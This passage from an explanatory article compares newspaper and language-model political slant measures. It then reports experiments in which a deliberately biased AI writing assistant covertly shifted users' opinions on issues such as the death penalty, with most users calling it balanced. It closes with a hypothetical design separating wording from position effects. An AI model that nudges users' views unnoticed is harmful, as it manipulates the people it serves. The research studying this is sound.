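Readers' views of a newspaper's slant match its word choice to some extent. Like Gentzkow and Shapiro, Djourelova compared her phrase scores, which covered only immigration, with readers' ratings on Mondo Times, in her case for 661 newspapers. Readers tended to rate newspapers with more Republican language as more conservative, and the pattern held when she removed "illegal immigrant" from the score. However, most of the newspapers had only one rating.

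The match looks weaker for language models. Hall reports that models often rate political bias differently from ordinary Americans, which is another reason for caution about LLM judges. Grok may be a case where readers disagree with a measure of emphasis. Respondents in the later survey rated it the most left-leaning model, but Grok 4 had the weakest left-wing lean on economic topics of the eight models in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*.

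That comparison is rough, because the topics differed and the versions of Grok may have differed too. But Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan adapted their prompt partly from the perceived-slant study, so other researchers could ask people to rate the same answers that the judge scored for emphasis.

Readers' ratings aren't a perfect standard either, because people may see an accurate statement as slanted. Like Stray and colleagues, Hall and colleagues kept mainly to questions of value.

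### Writing with a biased assistant

A slant can affect people who don't notice it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to report the same opinion afterwards.

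Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this to political subjects in 2026, in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

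On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions shifted toward that position.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance so they could measure how each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who used the biased assistant again moved towards the position it favoured, while the control group didn't. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, didn't change the size of the shift.

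Most people didn't notice the bias. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People in the perceived-slant study readily saw a lean, but they were comparing two answers and looking for slant, whereas the writers saw suggestions from only one side while concentrating on an essay.

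The assistant's bias was obvious. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested that the death penalty "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment". This suggestion supplied a position and a reason for it, as well as particular words. The experiments therefore show that a one-sided assistant can change people's opinions, at least briefly, but they don't show that partisan vocabulary alone would. An assistant that only suggested "undocumented" where the user might have typed "illegal" could have a much smaller effect, or none.

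The researchers also created the bias deliberately, using the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the half-point shift is not an estimate of the effect of an open-weight model's ordinary slant.

### An experiment that would separate words from positions

Such an experiment could use answers A to D from the earlier immigration example unchanged. Researchers could show each answer to a different random group and ask how slanted it is. The averages below are invented and use a scale from 0 (neutral) to 10 (strongly right-wing).

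| | Neutral words | Right-coded words |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral conclusion** | D: 0 | A: 1 |
| **Right-wing conclusion** | B: 4 | C: 6 |

The effect of each level is the average of two differences:

wording effect = [(A − D) + (C − B)] / 2 = (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5

position effect = [(B − D) + (C − A)] / 2 = (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5

In this example, the conclusion has three times the effect of the vocabulary. Right-coded words add 2 points when the conclusion is right-wing and 1 point when it is neutral. Adding Answer E, which has one-sided arguments, would test the effect of emphasis.

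The researchers should also ask people for their own views on the policy, because the writing-assistant experiments suggest that a text can change opinions without seeming slanted. They would also need to ask people what each answer recommends, because the word "amnesty" might make Answer A seem to oppose legal status.

Detecting effects on opinion could require a very large sample. If the experiment had 10,000 people, each reading one answer, and used a yes-or-no question that splits opinion about evenly, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 2.8 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 0.8 points, the size of the AP result, would take more than 120,000 people. Ratings of slant need fewer people because each person can judge several answers.

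Neither the perceived-slant study nor the writing-assistant experiments used this design, and it isn't clear that anyone has tried it on text from language models. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan leave the effects of emphasis on users to future work. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge in *Framing the Narrative* that they didn't test how the models' shifting answers affect readers.
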